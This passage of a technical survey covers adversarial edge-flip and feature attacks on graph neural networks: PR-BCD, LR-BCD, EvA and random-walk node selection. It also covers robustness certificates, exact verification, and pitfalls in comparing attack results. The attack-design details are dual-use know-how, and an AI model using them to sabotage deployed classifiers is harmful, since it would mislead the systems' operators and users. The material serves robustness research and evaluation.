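| 2 | 99.9% | 82.0% |

Certifying a second addition is far harder than certifying a second deletion. The exact threshold for two additions is 99.86%. To show with 95% confidence that this threshold is met, the defender would need about 2,100 copies that all vote for the true class. A higher probability of adding edges would lower the threshold, but the model would have to classify papers in graphs with even more false edges. With the settings in the example, a copy of Cora-ML already contains about 3,200 real edges and 3,900 false ones.

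The guarantee is statistical because the defender can only estimate the vote shares. It applies only to the smoothed model and doesn't cover the original model's prediction on a single graph. If the vote falls short of the threshold, robustness is unknown.

Zhu and colleagues used this kind of certificate to compare GNNs. For every combination of additions and deletions, they measured the share of test nodes that the smoothed model classified correctly with a certificate, then summed these shares. By this measure, models that process a node's own features separately from its neighbours' were up to 11.1 times as robust as models that don't. Models that rely less on edges tend to score higher, so the measure is best read together with their accuracy.

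### Exact verification

An exact verifier resolves the undecided cases by finding a successful attack or proving that none exists. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents such a verifier, GNNev, for GraphSAGE-type models. GNNev represents each edge the attacker may flip as a yes-or-no variable and each layer of the network as a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for a graph within the budget on which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

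The search is feasible only if the program can first narrow the range of possible values inside the network. Suppose a node averages over one fixed neighbour with a value of at least 0 and two removable neighbours with values of at least 2 and 3. The attacker could also add two neighbours with values as low as −3 and −2. A simple bound that ignores the budget gives a minimum average of $(0-3-2)/3=-1.67$. With a budget of one flip, the minimum is $(0+2+3-3)/4=0.5$.

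GNNev also starts with only the last layer of the network and uses such bounds for the rest. If no attack is possible under these bounds, it has proved the prediction robust. Otherwise it adds the previous layer and repeats the check. This saves a lot of computation because each additional layer brings in many more nodes.

The tests used three-layer models on Cora, Citeseer and two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon and Yelp, the largest of which is Yelp with tens of thousands of reviews. The verifier needs to process only the nodes within three hops of the target, since no others can affect it. With a budget of two deletions, GNNev finished every node within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer. These times are for models that add up neighbours' vectors, and for a weaker check that considers only one competing class. When the check covered all competing classes, verification slowed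 noticeably at budgets of five or more deletions for models that take the maximum over neighbours. Most predictions that GNNev examined could be changed with a small budget, and models that average over neighbours were the most vulnerable.

Liu and colleagues report that RobLight, another verifier from 2025, is faster than theirs. It handles only changes to edges.

Additions remain the main difficulty. GNNev can verify them, but the computation grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may flip. The experiments therefore allowed only several randomly sampled additions per node, while a paper in Cora has about 2,700 possible new neighbours. A proof for the sampled edges does not rule out an attack that adds one of the others. The largest exact results are for deletions, which attacks rarely use when they can add edges.

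## Why measured attack strength differs between experiments

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because the experiments differ in much more than the search method. The table describes the main experiments from each attack's original paper. LR-BCD is a 2023 variant of PR-BCD that also limits the number of flips at each node.

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker uses | Victims | Budget | Weights | Nodes in largest graph |
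|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | one node | graph, some labels, surrogate | GCN, Column Network, DeepWalk | target's degree plus 2 | mostly retrained | 2,810 |
| GradArgmax (2018) | one node | gradients | GCN | one deletion | fixed | 2.4 million |
| RL-S2V (2018) | one node | predicted classes | GCN | one deletion | fixed | 2.4 million |
| PGD (2019) | many nodes | gradients | GCN | 5% of all edges | fixed | 3,327 |
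| SGA (2020) | one node | graph, some labels, surrogate | GCN, SGC | target's degree | retrained | 232,965 |
| PR-BCD (2021) | one or many | gradients, all labels | GCN, PPRGo | share of all edges or of target's degree | mostly fixed | 111 million (one), 2.4 million (many) |
| LR-BCD (2023) | many nodes | gradients, all labels | GCN, GAT, GPRGNN | share of edges, plus a limit per node | fixed | 169,343 |
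| Attack on graph transformers (2025) | one or many | gradients | five transformers | share of edges | fixed | about 117 per graph |
| EvA (2025) | one or many | predictions, labels of targets | GCN, GAT, APPNP | share of edges at the targets | fixed | 169,343 |

### Converting budgets into flips

The next table shows how many edge flips common budgets allow in Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, for a paper with two links and for one with six.

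| Budget | Paper with 2 links | Paper with 6 links |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all edges, shared by the whole graph | up to 399 | up to 399 |
| Target's degree plus 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Target's degree | 2 | 6 |
| Half the target's degree | 1 | 3 |

A 5% budget allows 399 flips, an average of one for every seven papers, but the attacker doesn't have to spread them evenly. If a paper has two links, replacing both neighbours takes four flips (two deletions and two additions), or 0.05% of the graph's edges. The attacker could do this to 99 such papers within the budget.

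In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked a GCN on Cora-ML using PR-BCD with budgets of 10% and 25% of edges. Most of the successfully attacked nodes received more flips than they had edges. Rewiring a node this much may change its true class, so a changed prediction is not always an error. Gosch and colleagues report that earlier work on artificial graphs found that a node's true class usually changes when the flips outnumber its edges.

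Edge budgets given as percentages are not comparable between studies either, because the studies take the percentage of different quantities. In Geisler and colleagues' global attacks, a 5% budget is 5% of all edges in the graph, or 399 flips on Cora-ML. In *EvA*, it is 5% of the edges that touch the 281 test nodes, or about 75 flips. Gosch and colleagues take 5% of half the sum of the attacked nodes' degrees, which gives about 40 flips for a test set of the same size. They also report 5% of Cora-ML's edges as 798 changes, apparently counting each edge twice. The budgets in *EvA* and Gosch and colleagues' study may be closer in practice than their formulas suggest, because PR-BCD with a 10% budget left a GCN with similar accuracy in both, 57.4% and 58.5%.

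### LR-BCD and the limit at each node

Gosch and colleagues designed LR-BCD to attack many nodes at once without completely rewiring any of them. It keeps the shared budget but also limits the flips at each node to half the node's number of links, rounded down. On ogbn-arxiv, the limit is a quarter. The shared budget is still necessary because the local limits alone would allow almost 4,000 flips on Cora-ML.

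LR-BCD searches like PR-BCD, taking gradient steps on random blocks of node pairs, but it uses a different projection. Finding the nearest set of flip values that respects thousands of separate limits is hard, so LR-BCD sorts the flips by value and accepts them in that order, skipping any flip that would exceed the limit at either of its two nodes.

Suppose the shared budget is three flips. Node $a$ has four links, $b$ and $c$ have two each, and $e$ and $g$ have six each, so their limits are 2, 1, 1, 3 and 3.

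| Flip, in order of value | Decision |
|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | accept |
| $b$–$c$ | skip, because $b$ has reached its limit |
| $a$–$c$ | accept |
| $a$–$e$ | skip, because $a$ has reached its limit |
| $e$–$g$ | accept |

Without local limits, the attacker would take the top three flips. During the search, flips are fractional, and each counts toward the limits only by its fractional value. The sorting adds little computation, so LR-BCD scales about as well as PR-BCD.

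The table gives accuracy after both attacks, which Gosch and colleagues computed on the victim itself.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| PubMed | GCN | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 80.7% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 33.1% | 27.1% |
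| Citeseer | GAT | 68.4% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 35.7% | 29.4% |

On Cora-ML, the local limit has little effect on a GCN's accuracy under attack at a 10% budget, but at 25% it keeps accuracy 7 to 14 points higher. Some of this protection may be a side effect of rounding. The limit is half of a node's links, rounded down, so LR-BCD can never connect a target to a node with a single link. Such nodes are among the most damaging false neighbours for a GCN.

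PR-BCD missed stronger attacks on GAT. Every set of flips available to LR-BCD is also available to PR-BCD, which has no local limits, so PR-BCD's best possible attack must do at least as much damage as LR-BCD's. Yet LR-BCD did more damage in all four comparisons in the GAT rows. At the 25% budget, PR-BCD therefore overstated GAT's accuracy under attack by at least six points.

Loose budgets also favour models that make little use of the graph. When Gosch and colleagues trained a model on graphs repeatedly altered by an attack without local limits, the model learned to almost ignore the edges. Such a model resists edge flips but loses most of the information that graph neural networks are meant to use.

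### Models that remember the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues point out that perfect robustness is trivial in the transductive setting, because the training graph already contains the test nodes and their true edges. A defender can store the training graph and run the model on it whenever an altered graph arrives. The predictions never change, so accuracy is the same with or without an attack, however many edges the attacker flips.

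They prove that this trick is an optimal solution to adversarial training, where the defender looks for the weights that do best under the worst permitted attack. The proof assumes that the stored model has the lowest possible error on the clean graph. An attacker can always choose to change nothing, so no model can do better under the worst attack than the best model does on the clean graph. The trick fails in an inductive experiment because the stored graph doesn't contain the new nodes.

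Training can produce a similar defense by accident. Earlier defenses often used self-training, in which a first model predicts the classes of the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these predictions as if they were true labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the first model's clean-graph predictions for them. Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training, the two parts of the defense that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019. On Cora, self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust.

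They then produced almost perfect robustness with GPRGNN, a model that computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features and mixes them over up to ten hops:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\hat A^kH\Big).$$

Training sets the weights $\gamma_k$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model ignores the edges. Gosch and colleagues trained a model by combining self-training with attacks that could flip as many edges as the graph contained. The model correctly classified 82.0% of Cora's test papers without an attack, and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four different attacks with a budget of 100% of the edges. It had in effect memorized which features went with which predicted label.

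In the inductive setting, GPRGNN was only partly robust. On Cora, PR-BCD with a 25% budget lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 79.9% to 66.3%. The transductive version's accuracy was 81.6% at the same budget. The inductive model had trained against weaker attacks, with a 20% budget, so memorization may not explain the whole difference.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose the inductive setting for *EvA* because of this argument. They also restricted EvA to flipping edges with at least one end among the attacked nodes, partly because a defender who kept the training graph could easily undo a flip between two training nodes.

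In transductive tests on an ordinary GCN, PR-BCD with a 10% budget left 65.5% accuracy on Cora-ML, seven points more than in the inductive test. The GCN had no defense and no self-training, so deliberate memorization can't explain the difference. It also trained on a different graph in each setting, which alone could change how fragile its predictions are.

### Splits, retraining and the choice of targets

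Experimenters choose at random which nodes to label and which to test, and this can affect the measured accuracy more than the choice of attack does. In *EvA*'s inductive tests, GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 56.1% under a PR-BCD attack with a 10% budget, and the reported spread over the random splits was 11.1 points. For a GCN, the spread was usually between two and four points.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also varied how they drew the labelled nodes. Many experiments draw the same number of nodes from every class, which requires knowing the classes before choosing what to label. Drawing nodes regardless of class is more realistic, but for PR-BCD on a GCN it changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

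Retraining can make an attack look stronger or weaker. Geisler and colleagues computed PR-BCD's flips on a fixed GCN, then tested the same flips on a retrained one. On Cora-ML, with a budget of half the target node's degree, the success rate rose from 65% to 79%. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, it fell from 92% to 82%. The rise may come partly from retraining itself, and the fall from the model adapting to the altered edges.

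The standard set of 40 target nodes, which Zügner and colleagues introduced with Nettack, also affects the results. On Cora-ML, one edge flip is usually enough to get each of the ten low-margin nodes misclassified, so any competent attack should reach a success rate of about 25% from them alone. The ten high-margin nodes lower the success rate when the budget is small. The success rate over all 40 is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for an average node.

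Researchers also report the same damage in different ways. If an attack lowers accuracy from 70% to 35%, one study may report a loss of 35 points, and another a success rate of 50% because half of the correct predictions changed.

### What a real attacker would need

Most of these experiments give the attacker the whole graph, many or all of the labels, and either the model itself or enough data to train a good surrogate. A global attacker can usually also flip an edge between any two nodes. In a social network, an attacker would need control of at least one account to remove a friendship between two other users, and both users would normally have to agree to add one.

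Papers on injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes, often object that changing the existing graph is unrealistic. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) says that changing existing nodes requires high authority, and *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point about existing edges. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that large changes can set off alarms in defense systems. Injection removes only part of the difficulty, because a new account still needs links to existing ones.

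#### Attackers with access to few nodes

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, tested a much weaker attacker, who sees the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker can change only 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora, and cannot change the best-connected 10% because such nodes, like celebrities' accounts, would be hard to hack. The attack changes node features, not edges, so the results show what an attacker can do with limited access but don't measure how well edge flips would work.

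The attacker has to decide which nodes to change. Ma and colleagues score each node by how often short random walks from all over the graph end there:

$$I_i=\sum_j\,[M^L]_{ji}.$$

Here $M_{ji}$ is the probability of stepping from $j$ to $i$, where a step can also stay in place, and $L$ is the number of steps, which is four in the experiments. In the Nettack example, $v$ has two neighbours with no other links, so a single step gives $v$ a score of $\frac13+\frac12+\frac12\approx1.33$ and each neighbour a score of 0.83. Under simplifying assumptions, this score is proportional to the expected rise in the model's loss when the attacker changes the node.

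Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss but soon stopped lowering accuracy, because the chosen nodes often influenced the same targets. Ma and colleagues therefore pick nodes one at a time. After each choice, they exclude the node's direct neighbours and stop counting the targets it strongly influences. The table compares this method with random selection for a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer JK-Net, which combines the outputs of all its layers.

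| Graph | Victim | No attack | Random nodes | Chosen nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Cora | JK-Net | 86.2% | 68.8% | 52.7% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% |
| Citeseer | JK-Net | 72.9% | 60.8% | 46.6% |
| PubMed | GCN | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| PubMed | JK-Net | 85.8% | 75.9% | 62.1% |

JK-Net loses far more accuracy than the GCN, probably because each changed node can affect targets up to seven hops away. The new method works less well on the GCN. On Cora, choosing the permitted nodes with the most links reduced accuracy to 78.2%, slightly lower than the new method did.

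The attacker also knows more than the setup suggests. Ma and colleagues add the same numbers to the features of every chosen node. They use the victim model's gradients, averaged over the whole graph, to choose which features to change and in which direction. They argue that someone who knew the subject would have this much information anyway. The added amount can also turn a 0-or-1 word feature into 2 or −1, which no real abstract could produce.

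Later work on edge flips has relaxed some of these requirements, but not all of them in the same attack. In EvA, an attacker who controls 1,000 nodes still needs a very large number of queries. The attacker in *Blackknife* needs no queries and sees little of the graph, but can rewire the targets' own links.

#### Worst cases and practical danger

Critics conclude that worst-case attacks exaggerate the practical danger. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, so weaker attacks also matter for security. But like Geisler and colleagues, they defend assuming full knowledge when measuring robustness. A successful attack proves that a harmful graph exists within the budget, and a defender can't be sure that no one will find it.

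Wanting to test against the worst case is a good reason to assume the attacker has full knowledge, since an attacker can steal a model or approximate it with a surrogate. It is a weaker reason to allow flips anywhere in the graph. The operator of a social network knows that users cannot delete friendships between other people, and can exclude such flips from the test without assuming anything about the attacker's skill. For that operator, a more useful worst case is an attacker who knows everything but controls a limited number of accounts.
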